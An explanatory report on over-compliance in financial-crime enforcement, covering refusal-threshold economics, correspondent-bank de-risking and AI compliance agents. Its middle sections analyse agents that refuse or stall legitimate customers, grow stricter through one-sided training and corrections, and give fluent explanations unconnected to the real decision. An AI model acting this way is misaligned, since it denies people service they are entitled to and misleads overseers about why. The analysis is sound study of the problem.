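# Over-Compliance by AI Agents That Enforce Rules, and How It Spreads Along Chains of Agents

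## What is over-compliance, and where are AI agents taking over rule enforcement?

Over-compliance means restricting more than a rule requires to avoid any risk of breaking it. Much of the evidence comes from finance, where the law requires banks and payment firms to help enforce rules against money laundering and sanctions evasion. A bank that over-complies turns away, blocks or cuts off people and payments that the rules permit. Here, "wrongful refusals" means these decisions, even though a bank may often lawfully decline a customer it was also free to accept. Banks have begun to hand parts of this enforcement work to AI agents, which are programs that use large language models to look things up, operate other software and work through a task in several steps.

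### One payment, four checks

Suppose a small British charity wants to send £6,000 to a clinic in Lebanon. Both are genuine, and no rule forbids the payment.

The bank first checked the charity when it opened its account. Anti-money-laundering rules, which aim to stop criminals from passing off the proceeds of crime as honest income, require a bank to find out who its customers are. Staff ask for the charity's registration and its trustees' identity documents, ask where its money comes from, and assign a risk rating. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) points out that in older systems the rating could then stay the same for years, whatever the customer did.

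When the charity orders the payment, its bank runs a sanctions check. Sanctions lists name people and organisations that a government or international body has barred others from dealing with. Sanctions authorities include the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, its British counterpart, the UN Security Council and the European Union. Banks and payment firms may not serve parties on the lists that bind them, or process those parties' transactions. Allen and Hatfield (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* that firms are pushed to automate screening because there are so many payments. The software compares names and addresses with the lists, often accepting approximate matches to catch variant spellings. One of the charity's trustees has a name similar to a listed person's.

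The transaction monitor then looks for suspicious patterns in how money moves. A simple version flags any cash deposit above a fixed sum. The charity might set off the monitor because its income arrives in bursts after each appeal, or because it has never sent money to Lebanon before. If staff conclude that the activity is suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

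The charity's bank (the respondent) has no branch in Lebanon and relies on a larger bank (the correspondent) to transfer the money across the border. The correspondent, which has never dealt with the charity, screens the payment again under its own policy.

### Why the payment might fail

If the money never arrives, the bank may have mistaken the trustee for the listed person with the similar name. In a mistaken match like this, a date of birth or an address would often be enough to tell the two people apart.

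Or the bank may have stopped serving any charity that works near conflict zones. This is called de-risking, which means ending or restricting business with a whole class of customers instead of assessing each one. Proving its identity won't get the charity its account back, because the bank hasn't mistaken it for anyone else.

The bank may instead have calculated that checking this customer properly costs more each year than the account earns, and closed the account for commercial reasons.

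These cases can look identical to the charity, particularly if the bank gives no reasons, and people often confuse them. But they have different remedies. Better matching software helps the trustee whose name triggered a false match, but not a charity whose whole sector the bank has dropped. Cheaper checks might keep the unprofitable account open.

Not all of these cases are over-compliance in the strict sense, either. De-risking counts when the bank's motive is to avoid any possible breach. A mistaken match is an ordinary error if the bank investigates and releases the payment, but it becomes over-compliance if the bank refuses the payment without investigating. The commercial closure is the hardest to classify because the rules create the cost that makes the customer unprofitable, but the bank isn't closing the account to avoid a breach.

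An alert is a warning that a case may break a rule, and it becomes a refusal only if a person or system acts on it. The bank can clear the alert, ask for a document, hold the payment while a person reviews it, or report the matter and carry on. According to Allen and Hatfield, false alerts create extra compliance work, slow payments through manual review, and harm the customer's experience, all of which can happen without a refusal. Still, a hold does much the same damage as a refusal if the clinic needs the money this week.

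### How rare targets produce false alerts

A false positive is a legitimate case that a check flags, and a false negative is a prohibited case that it passes. Recall is the share of prohibited cases that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually prohibited. The base rate is the share of all cases that are prohibited and, unlike recall and precision, does not depend on the check.

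A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are on a sanctions list, a base rate of 0.01%. Its check catches 95% of the listed customers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly listed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not listed | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%. More than 99 alerts in every 100 concern somebody who is not on the list, although the check classifies 99% of all customers correctly. (A check that flagged nobody at all would classify 99.99% correctly, which is why overall accuracy is a poor guide here.) In general:

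precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Reducing false flags would raise precision far more than catching more listed customers. If the check caught every listed customer, precision would rise only to 1.0%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate customers instead of 1%, precision would reach 8.7%. With the original check and a base rate of 1%, precision would be 49%. Real base rates are low. Nie and colleagues put confirmed suspicious cases at under 1% of all transactions.

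The phrase "false positive rate" is confusing because it has two meanings in this field. In the formula, it means the share of legitimate cases that the check flags, which is 1% in the example. Nie and colleagues also repeat a common figure, that rule-based systems have false positive rates above 95%. That figure makes sense only as the share of alerts that are false, since no bank flags 95% of its honest customers. By that definition, the example check has a rate of 99.1%.

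The amount of harm depends on how the bank handles its 10,094 alerts. Examining each one for twenty minutes would take staff about 3,400 hours. If the bank instead refuses every customer flagged, it turns away 9,999 legitimate customers to stop 95 listed ones, and still serves the five listed customers it missed. A bank may still favor refusal, because a missed case can bring a penalty from the sanctions authority, while the bank rarely loses more than the customer when it refuses someone wrongly.

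The charity's payment faces four checks. In accumulation, each added check raises the total number of refusals, even if no check influences another. In a cascade, one agent's warning or refusal makes later agents more likely to refuse. For example, a correspondent bank may learn of the first bank's alert and stop a payment it would otherwise have passed.

### What a compliance agent does

A compliance agent is an AI system that gathers evidence, applies a rule, and recommends or takes an action such as clearing, escalating or refusing. For the alert on the charity's trustee, it would retrieve the identity documents and the sanctions entry, compare dates of birth and addresses, look at past payments, find the relevant passage of the bank's policy, and write a short note with a recommendation.

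Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited a pipeline of this kind that monitors Bitcoin transactions. One agent investigates, using a limited set of tools, and another retrieves the regulatory clauses that seem to apply. A language model acting as judge sees a risk score from an earlier detector and gives a verdict. Another component then tests whether the cited clauses support that verdict. A fixed rule can also flag the case whenever the risk score of a wallet (roughly, a Bitcoin account) is high enough, whatever the judge concluded. The pipeline has four possible outcomes, from clearing the case to a suspicious activity report. Refusing the customer is not one of them, so whoever receives the output would make that decision.

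The audit attributed about 94% of the credit for the flags to the fixed wallet rule. The judge also raised some flags, but on lawful transactions, and the component that tests its citations cancelled most of them. The component that explains a decision may therefore not be the one that made it, and a charity that asks why its payment stopped could receive fluent reasoning that had no bearing on the outcome. This also matters for research on over-refusal, the machine-learning term for an AI model declining a request or action that its policy permits, because the caution of a pipeline with a language model in it may come from a conventional threshold.

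Goldman Sachs describes a similar mix of fixed rules and judgement. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, says conventional software already handles most cases and the agents are for the exceptions, such as an identity document close to expiry. The agents, which run on Anthropic's Claude model, read a new client's documents and decide whether to ask for another one. They also decide whether a spouse who co-owns a company needs a separate identity check. Argenti calls these "micro decisions within boundaries", and people remain in the loop.

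Small decisions of this sort can still exclude people. A charity with a trustee abroad may give up when asked for one more document, even though the request does not count as a refusal. The bank is legally responsible for the result either way. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that regulators are increasingly clear that adopting AI does not transfer accountability.

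### How much banks let agents decide

McKinsey's article *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes an ambition for agents to carry out identity checks, monitor transactions and take sanctions investigations "from alert to case closure", under human oversight. As of 2026, agents do less than this in practice.

The most detailed official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Fewer had agents that carry out actions within preset rules (46%), need a person's approval for certain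 actions (22%) or have broad autonomy (2%). Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

These figures cover agents for every purpose, and the most common kinds write code or help with office work, so the 80% is weak evidence about compliance departments. The 46% is more relevant, because an agent doesn't need broad autonomy to hold a payment whenever a preset rule is triggered. The low figure for approving customer outcomes also offers limited reassurance, since a firm can forbid an agent to accept an applicant and still let it hold payments or keep asking for documents.

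The nearest worldwide equivalent is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), whose respondents include 352 financial firms. It finds that 52% of firms use or are piloting some kind of AI for anti-money-laundering work and identity checks, with about 24% in full deployment. It also finds that 52% use or are piloting agents for some purpose. The two figures match by coincidence and don't show that half of financial firms have agents doing compliance work, because many firms in the first group use older machine learning and many in the second have agents only in other departments.

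Surveys by companies that sell compliance software suggest a lower share. Hawk, one such vendor, reports that 22% of banks use AI operationally or at scale in transaction monitoring, 16% in sanctions screening and 12% in case management and investigations. Case management and investigations are closest to what a compliance agent does, but that figure includes AI of every type. In early 2025 another vendor, SAS, surveyed 850 members of an association of anti-money-laundering specialists and found 18% with AI or machine learning in production and 40% with no plans for it.

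Banks that use agents on alerts mostly talk about speed. The Omaha bank FNBO says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). A person still makes the decision, at least formally.

How much that person adds is uncertain. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that reviewers will stop noticing mistakes because the model is usually right. This effect has not yet been measured, but heavier workloads could contribute to it. Argenti expects the same group of people at Goldman to handle five to ten times as many cases. A reviewer with a fifth of the time per case will probably accept more of the agent's recommendations, including wrong ones, so a system that its owner classes as decision support will in practice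 decide cases. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI. Checks on the agents are also inconsistent. DIGIT reports that 94% of the British firms that answered the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. A firm with neither would be slow to notice that its agents had begun to turn away people whom the rules allow it to serve.

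## Why would a rule enforcer refuse people it should serve?

A bank can turn away legitimate customers even when it judges everyone's risk correctly. Wrongly refusing a customer costs it much less than accepting one it should have refused, so even a small doubt can make refusal cheaper.

### The refusal threshold

Let p be the chance that a customer is prohibited, given everything the bank knows. Suppose that serving a legitimate customer earns the bank B, serving a prohibited one costs it L in penalties and other losses, and refusing earns nothing. On average, serving the customer brings in

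(1 − p) × B − p × L

This falls below zero, and the bank does better to refuse, when

p > B ÷ (B + L)

With B at $50 and L at $50,000, the threshold is 50 ÷ 50,050, or about 0.1%. The bank would therefore refuse someone who is 99.8% likely to be legitimate. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives such a threshold for any classifier whose two errors have different costs. He points out that declining a large credit card transaction can be rational even when it is most likely genuine.

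The bank's $50 leaves out what the account is worth to everyone else. Suppose the full value of the service, including the bank's share, is $1,000, and a prohibited customer does $50,000 of harm. Society then benefits from serving anyone whose chance of being prohibited is below 1,000 ÷ 51,000, or about 2%. If 1,000 applicants each have a 0.5% chance of being prohibited, about 995 are legitimate. The bank would earn $49,750 from the legitimate applicants and lose $250,000 on the other five, so it refuses them all. Serving them all would have left society $745,000 better off. A rational bank refuses every legitimate customer whose risk lies between 0.1% and 2%, even though society would benefit from serving them.

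The gap depends on the assumed harm. If one missed launderer did $1 million of harm, society's threshold would also be about 0.1%, and the bank's threshold would be right. The bank is too strict only if the ratio of its penalty to its earnings is higher than the ratio of the harm to the full value of the service. The harm done by one missed launderer is hard to estimate in dollars, so the formula shows how over-compliance can arise but not how common it is.

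In 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using its network to copy music through Napster, and Yale promptly blocked Napster. The university carried the legal risk, while its students received most of the benefit of access. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) argues that, for this reason, making internet providers pay for all the harm their users do would lead them to block too much.

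Hamdani accepts only in part that competition closes the gap. Customers who value a service will pay for it, and one with a 1% chance of being prohibited would have to pay the bank about $505 to be worth serving, which is well below $1,000. But bargaining is costly, and a gatekeeper's interests match its users' only where it shares in their gains, as an auction site does when it takes a percentage of each sale. Banking has further obstacles. Much of the value of the British charity's payment goes to patients in Lebanon, who are not the bank's customers. A launderer might also pay a $505 fee more readily than a charity would, so the customers who accept the fee could be riskier on average.

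### Unclear rules

A bank often cannot tell in advance how much checking its supervisor will consider enough, and the supervisor's own staff can be unsure too. Some federal examiners did not know how much checking they could reasonably expect of banks that served money transmitters (firms that send money for their customers), according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Officials at two regulators opposed explicit criteria, arguing that banks would then do only the minimum.

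The classic analysis of this problem is Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. The two had set out a model a year earlier in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985). In it, a firm chooses how much of a risky activity, x, to undertake. The firm gains G(x) and does H(x) of harm to others. The best level for society, x*, is the point at which a little more activity would add as much harm as gain. The law sets a maximum, but the firm discovers where it lies only after acting. F(x) is the probability that the firm turns out to have exceeded it, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. Its expected payoff is G(x) − F(x)H(x), and at x* a small increase in activity changes that payoff at the rate

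[1 − F(x*)] × H′(x*) − F′(x*) × H(x*)

where H′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The part before the minus sign is an incentive to do too much, since the firm may escape paying for the extra harm. The part after it is an incentive to do too little, since extra activity makes the firm more likely to pay the whole bill. The firm over-complies when the incentive to do too little is stronger.

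Suppose a bank accepts customer risk in units that each do $1,000 of expected harm, and ten units is best for society. An examiner will later set the limit somewhere between eight and twelve, with every value equally likely. At ten units, the bank has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit and paying $10,000, an expected cost of $5,000. At nine, it has a 25% chance of paying $9,000, an expected cost of $2,250. Giving up the tenth unit therefore saves the bank $2,750 and loses it a little over $1,000 in earnings. Dropping to eight units removes the remaining $2,250. The bank behaves as if the strictest possible limit applied, even though it receives the full value of its services and the examiner errs equally in both directions.

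The result reverses if the bank pays only for the harm above the limit. Going from ten units to eleven would then add $625 to the expected payment but earn the bank nearly $1,000, so it would take on too much risk. A large penalty for a slight breach is therefore what causes over-compliance. Banks probably face such penalties, because a supervisor that finds a compliance programme inadequate can punish the whole failing, not just the last few accounts.

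Two of the model's assumptions fit banks imperfectly. The model assumes that firms are indifferent to risk, but Calfee and Craswell show that a firm that dislikes risk has a stronger incentive to over-comply when it must pay for all the harm. The model also assumes that firms choose along a continuous scale, but a bank either accepts or refuses a given customer. A bank's policy on how much risk to accept is still a matter of degree, so this second mismatch matters less than it seems.

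Detection matters more, because if most breaches never come to light whatever the bank does, the incentive to do too much can be stronger. A bank might then be strict where examiners look, such as with charities that send money to conflict zones, and lax about launderers whose accounts look ordinary. Errors are also not necessarily balanced. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, argues that banks fear examiners who judge an old decision by what happened afterwards, which would make the effective limit stricter than the written one.

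In a later paper, *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that a firm may respond to greater uncertainty with slightly more or less effort, and that the main effect is to make the firm worse off. For a bank, though, that loss could itself lead to refusals if it makes a whole class of customer no longer worth serving.

### Crying wolf

When in doubt, a bank can also file a suspicious activity report and carry on. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models what happens when the fine for failing to report is very high. A bank can pay to examine a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is money laundering. It then decides whether to report, and each report has a cost. The government investigates reported transfers more thoroughly than unreported ones. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't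 report, but not for reporting an innocent transfer.

Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transfer that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks clean has a 0.11% chance. Suppose also that examining a transfer costs $10, reporting it costs $500, and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. In Takáts's equations, the bank gains from examining transfers only if the fine for unreported laundering exceeds about $0.7 million. Above about $44.6 million, reporting every transfer, even those that look clean, is cheaper for the bank. The chance that a reported transfer is laundering then drops from 8.3% to 1%, the same as for a transfer picked at random, and the government catches no more launderers than if the bank had reported nothing.

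American data from 1996 to 2004 fit this account. Fines rose steeply and banks filed many more reports, but federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The US agency that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not they suspected anything. This evidence is weak, because Takáts has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed constant, and prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001.

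However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections, found that inspections led banks to report more and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This fits the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting, but it means that more reports are not in themselves a sign of crying wolf. American reports have not become worthless. In a survey for GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), an estimated 72% of the staff at six federal agencies who had conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used bank reports in them.

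Takáts's model covers only reports, but banks' own policies link reports to refusals. In GAO's 2019 survey of banks that served money transmitters, 40 had closed at least one such account for reasons connected with money-laundering risk, and 30 of those gave suspicious activity reports on the account as a reason. One examiner said that banks generally close an account automatically after a set number of reports. The sample is too small to represent all banks, and some of those reports were surely justified. But under a policy of automatic closure, a bank that files reports merely to protect itself will eventually close the accounts of customers it never seriously suspected.

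### The fixed cost of checking

Some customers are not worth serving even at no risk at all. If the checks that the law requires cost c for each account, the threshold becomes

(B − c) ÷ (B + L)

With B still at $50, a check that costs $15 lowers the threshold from 0.10% to 0.07%. Once the cost of the check, c, reaches $50, the threshold is zero, and the bank refuses the customer no matter how strong the evidence of innocence is.

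GAO estimated that checks on new accounts at 11 American banks in 2018 cost an average of $15 per account, with a range from $5 to $44. Staff spent about half an hour on a personal account and more than an hour on a business one. Suspicious accounts cost far more. The cost per suspicious activity report ranged from about $300 to about $18,000. At one very large bank it was $499, about what an account earning $50 a year brings in over ten years. These averages divide the cost of all monitoring by the number of reports filed, so they overstate the cost of one more report, and the $18,000 figure comes from a small bank that filed only two. Even so, a group of customers whose payments often trigger alerts can become unprofitable even if every alert is false.

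Small banks spend proportionally more on compliance, which took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and 0.6% at the three largest. Bank representatives told GAO in a separate study that charities working abroad are also expensive to check, because banks have to investigate whether money in high-risk countries could reach the wrong people. When the US Treasury named profitability as the main cause of de-risking in 2023, the law firm Davis Polk objected that compliance costs are part of what makes these customers unprofitable.

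### How an owner's incentives reach an AI agent

An AI agent pays no fines and earns nothing from customers, but it may refuse people as though its own money were at stake. This is because its owner can be fined, earns money from customers, and controls how the agent works.

The most direct cause is the owner's instructions. A bank might tell an agent never to clear a payment that could involve a listed party, and say nothing about the harm of stopping a legitimate one. That amounts to setting B to zero in the formula, which lowers the threshold to zero, so any doubt justifies refusal. A language model does not do this calculation, but an instruction that mentions only one kind of error gives it no reason to avoid the other.

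The owner may also set a numerical threshold outside the language model, like the wallet rule in the Bitcoin pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited. Rewording the model's instructions would have changed little in that case.

Training can give an agent a refusal threshold that nobody wrote down. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point for clearing a legitimate case, deducts 1,000 points for clearing a prohibited one, and gives nothing for a refusal. The agent does best by refusing whenever the probability that a case is prohibited exceeds about 0.1%, the same threshold the bank set. The mix of training examples can have a similar effect. Because prohibited cases are so rare, developers often remove many of the legitimate ones from the training data. By Elkan's formula, if a classifier normally flags a case at 50% probability, keeping only one in every 1,000 legitimate examples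 makes it flag at a true probability of about 0.1%. Elkan warns that changing the mix has little effect on some standard learning methods, and advises setting the threshold explicitly instead. An agent that learns from analysts' past decisions can also learn their threshold, including any caution that came from fear of a fine.

After deployment, the errors that reviewers hear about shape the agent further. If the agent misses a money launderer, the bank may learn of it from a police inquiry or a supervisor's finding, and then tighten the agent's instructions. The bank doesn't hear about a legitimate customer who gives up and leaves, unless they complain. Banks do notice false alerts, because staff must spend time on them, and that creates some pressure to loosen the system. But refusing the customer also gets rid of the alert, and costs less than investigating it. If most corrections follow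 missed crimes, the agent will become stricter over time without anyone deciding that it should.

An owner could use the same controls to make an agent less strict than human staff. In one example, Elkan assigns a cost of $20 to refusing a legitimate card transaction, because it annoys the customer. A bank that charged its agent $950 for each wrongful refusal would raise the threshold from 0.1% to 2%, where society would put it. The agent would apply that threshold because, unlike human staff, it has no career to protect. But the bank would still pay the penalties and earn only $50 a customer, so it has little reason to choose the higher figure unless something outside the bank makes wrongful refusals expensive. Experiments on agents also have to separate caution that comes from the owner from any the model acquired in general training.

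### Would cheap checks solve the problem?

The best reason to expect fewer refusals is that AI could make checking cheap. At the banks GAO studied, monitoring and investigating alerts made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, and agents can do that work. An account that brings in $50 is unprofitable at any level of risk if the required checks cost $60. If that cost fell to $5, the account would be worth having as long as the risk was below 0.09%.

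Better information could help even more than lower costs. A customer with a 1% chance of being prohibited is almost certainly legitimate, but currently too risky for the bank to serve. If an investigation could establish whether the customer is prohibited, the bank would gain by paying up to $49.50 for it and serving the customer if the result was clean. The bank would therefore refuse the customer if it had to pay $100 for a human investigator's time, but would investigate if an agent could do the work for $5. Even an imperfect check could be enough. If it catches 95% of prohibited customers and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, a customer who passes has about a 0.05% chance of being prohibited, which is below the bank's threshold. The bank's interests would still differ from society's, but it would refuse far fewer people it should serve.

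Further checking helps only if the agent finds new evidence. A second look at the same name and the same thin file may produce a more fluent explanation without changing p. Checks that are easy for the agent can also create work for the customer, who has to find each extra document the agent requests. In GAO's survey, 28 of the 40 banks that had closed money transmitters' accounts said one reason was that a customer had not supplied information the bank needed.

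The main objection is that supervisors may respond to cheaper checks by expecting more of them. They would have a reasonable argument. Calfee and Craswell describe one common idea of reasonable care as the point where the cost of a further precaution equals its benefit, so a cheaper precaution raises the standard. A supervisor might accept an annual review of the charity while a review takes an analyst half a day, but expect one for every payment once an agent can do it in a minute. If the number of checks grows tenfold while the cost of each falls by 90%, the bank saves nothing and the charity faces ten times as many chances of a false alert.

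Cheap reporting also brings back crying wolf. In Takáts's model, the cost of each report stops a bank from reporting everything, and he warned in 2006 that technology would lower that cost. If an agent cut the cost in the earlier example from $500 to $50, the fine at which the bank starts to report every transfer would fall from $44.6 million to $4.5 million. A bank that used to report carefully could then start reporting indiscriminately under the same penalty.

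Neither outcome is inevitable. Supervisors could let banks keep part of the saving, for example by accepting fewer checks on low-risk accounts. Davis Polk similarly said that the Treasury's plan to set national priorities for anti-money-laundering work would reduce costs only if supervisors accepted less effort on everything else. Cheaper checks would help small, low-risk accounts most, because cost is the main reason banks refuse them. A charity that pays a clinic in Lebanon would benefit less, because its bank would still be weighing a $50 account against a $50,000 penalty, and the documents that might settle the doubt may not exist.

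## What happened when banks cut off whole classes of customers?

In June 2014 US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation. The largest earlier fine of this kind was $1.9 billion, against HSBC in December 2012 for money laundering. The US Department of Justice made clear in 2014 that a US court could try a case over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the American financial system.

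*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes the fine as a shock that sped up a retreat by correspondent banks. A correspondent moves money across borders for the customers of another bank, called the respondent. It has never met those customers, knows the respondent only from a distance, and earns little on each payment. After the fine, banks expected mistakes to cost more and spent more on avoiding them. Correspondent banking, which they had regarded as a low-risk business with low margins, now looked risky, and its margins were still low.

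Such a shock can sharply lower the refusal threshold. Suppose a correspondent bank earns $100,000 a year from a small respondent bank, spends $60,000 of that on checks, and would lose $20 million if a serious breach passed through the account. It gains by keeping the account as long as the yearly chance of a breach is below about 0.2%. BNP Paribas's fine was roughly eight times the amount it had set aside. If the correspondent comes to expect a penalty eight times as large, the threshold drops to 0.025%.

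### How many relationships ended

The best public figures come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), which the Bank for International Settlements hosts. The CPMI counts "active correspondents" from messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. If one country's banks send payment messages to three banks in the United States, that makes three active correspondents. The CPMI counts a bank once for each country it works with.

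| Region | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2022 | Whole period, 2011–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −4.1% | −5.7% | −6.6% | −5.9% | −47.1% |
| Oceania | −1.2% | −1.1% | −6.7% | −4.9% | −37.8% |
| Africa | −0.5% | −3.2% | −5.4% | −4.2% | −34.2% |
| Europe without Eastern Europe | −1.4% | −3.8% | −5.8% | −3.3% | −34.2% |
| Eastern Europe | −0.5% | −3.0% | −5.9% | −2.8% | −34.0% |
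| Asia | −1.6% | −2.0% | −5.2% | −1.7% | −29.9% |
| Northern America | −0.4% | −1.8% | −2.9% | −2.3% | −19.4% |

Added together, the committee's counts for smaller areas show a worldwide fall of about a third. The fall was far larger in some island regions, at 63% in Melanesia, 54% in Polynesia and 52% in the Caribbean.

The fine cannot have started the decline, because every region was already losing correspondents in 2012 and 2013. It may well have sped up the losses. In Eastern Europe the yearly loss doubled from 1.5% in 2013 to 3.0% in 2014, then reached 5.9% in 2017. But a single shock normally has its largest effect soon afterwards, and each region's worst year came between 2016 and 2020. Either banks took years to act on the fine or other pressures later added to its effect.

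The series ends with 2022, when the CPMI fulfilled its commitment to publish the data each year. The only later indication comes from the trade press, where Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* reports that the decline slowed through 2024 and 2025 and that the network is still smaller than before 2014. Its account of the later years needs some caution, because it puts the fall between 2011 and 2022 at about a quarter, less than the CPMI's own counts imply.

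Losing a correspondent bank did not necessarily stop payments. The value of cross-border payments kept growing while the number of correspondents fell, according to *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020). Using data on deposits between banks, Rice and von Peter estimated that in 2018 at least 14% of all pairs of countries had a direct link in a given direction. Another 74% could route a payment through a third country, and 6% through two. Only eight destinations could not receive money by these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2018), which monitors the global financial system for the G20 governments, identified no effect on the system's stability but remained concerned about particular countries and regions.

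Longer routes create their own problem, because checks accumulate along them. A payment that used to face two banks' checks may now face three or four.

The number of correspondent banks also falls for reasons unrelated to caution. Croatia lost 28% of its correspondents between 2011 and 2022, but it also lost 30% of its own banks, so the number of correspondents per local bank rose slightly. In Lebanon, where the British charity's clinic has its account, the number of correspondents fell by 55% and the value of payments fell by 82% over the same years. The country's banking system collapsed during that period, and many correspondents may have left because little business remained.

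### From the fine to the exporter

Borchert and colleagues studied how the withdrawal affected ordinary firms, using exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. To learn which local banks had lost correspondents, and when, they used interviews in which the chief executives of 20 banks gave their number of correspondents at different dates. They got the same information for three more banks from an online survey.

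The researchers then matched the banks' branches to exporters in the same village, town or city. They counted a firm as affected once at least one local branch had lost a correspondent relationship, whether or not the firm was a customer there. In the average affected place, about 60% of branches had lost one. They paired each affected firm with an unaffected exporter in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity. This left 23,751 firms in 706 places.

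Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed. Suppose a furniture maker in an affected town sees its exports fall from €100,000 to €60,000, while those of a similar firm elsewhere rise from €100,000 to €110,000. The estimated effect is a loss of €50,000 rather than €40,000, because the affected firm's exports would presumably have grown by €10,000 too.

In the year of the loss, affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than similar firms elsewhere. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue took longer to fall, but after two years it was 53% lower, counting firms that had stopped exporting. Affected firms sold more at home in later years, but their total revenue still fell. They employed 3.3% fewer people within a year and 11.8% fewer after four.

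In *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), Borchert and De Haas describe a revised version of the paper that compares firms according to their own main bank. They report that firms whose bank lost a correspondent were 5.2 percentage points less likely to go on exporting in the short term and 19.8 points less likely after four years, when export revenue was 57% lower. Small and young firms suffered most, as did firms whose bank already had few correspondents. Some firms closed. The Review of Financial Studies has accepted the paper, now titled *Broken Relationships* and listed under Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues.

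This is a documented chain of refusals among human institutions. US authorities punish one correspondent bank, others withdraw, a local bank loses access to international payments, and an exporter loses a sale. This can happen without suspicion spreading along the chain. The correspondent never assessed the furniture maker, and the local bank may trust the furniture maker as much as before, but it can no longer collect the payment from a buyer in Chicago.

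### How reliable are the estimates?

The estimates are right only if affected and unaffected firms would have followed the same trend had no correspondent bank left. But correspondents may have withdrawn from places where exports were about to fall anyway. Rice and von Peter found that countries with weak growth and trade lost more correspondents, so weak trade could have caused some of the withdrawals.

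Borchert and colleagues have a reasonable answer. By their main method, the two groups' exports followed the same path in the years before the loss. A second method found small differences, but these favoured the firms that were about to be affected, the opposite of what we would expect if the worry were justified. The researchers also found that local conditions, such as the size and productivity of firms, the state of the banks and the brightness of a town at night (a rough measure of economic activity), did not predict where the losses would fall.

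A harder problem is that a bank that loses a correspondent may also have other troubles. If it cuts its lending, exporters will suffer for that reason too. The study adjusts for local loan growth and for how well capitalised the local banks are, which helps, but it can't adjust for what it doesn't measure. The data also cover thousands of firms, but at most 23 banks lost correspondents, and each loss affects every town where the bank has a branch. The 2023 version calculates its margins of error as though each town were a separate case, so they are probably too narrow.

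It is fairly safe to conclude that exporters lost substantial business, but the size of the long-run effect is the least certain part. A drop of 35 points is very large, given that losing one relationship at one branch is enough to put a whole town in the affected group. The later figure of 20 points comes from a different comparison, and the data on main banks mostly cover larger firms, so neither figure can be treated as a simple correction of the other. The short-run effects in the two versions are much closer, at 3.8 and 5.2 points.

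A broader test supports the same conclusion. Borchert and colleagues compared trade in 17 countries in emerging Europe during the twelve months before the BNP Paribas fine and the twelve months after it. Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in countries that lost many correspondent banks than in those that lost few, and import growth fell by 24 points more. Export growth had averaged 15% before the fine. Because the fighting in Ukraine began in the same year, the researchers repeated the analysis without Russia and Ukraine as trading partners and found similar results. They acknowledge that this test is weaker than the one on firms. It groups countries by the correspondents they lost between January 2011 and June 2016, so some losses came before the fine and others came after the trade they are supposed to explain.

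Rice and von Peter report that the World Bank found only limited effects on the economy as a whole in eight emerging economies. Local banks there managed with fewer correspondent banks, at a higher price. These findings don't rule out serious harm to individual firms, since a national economy can absorb losses that ruin a small exporter.

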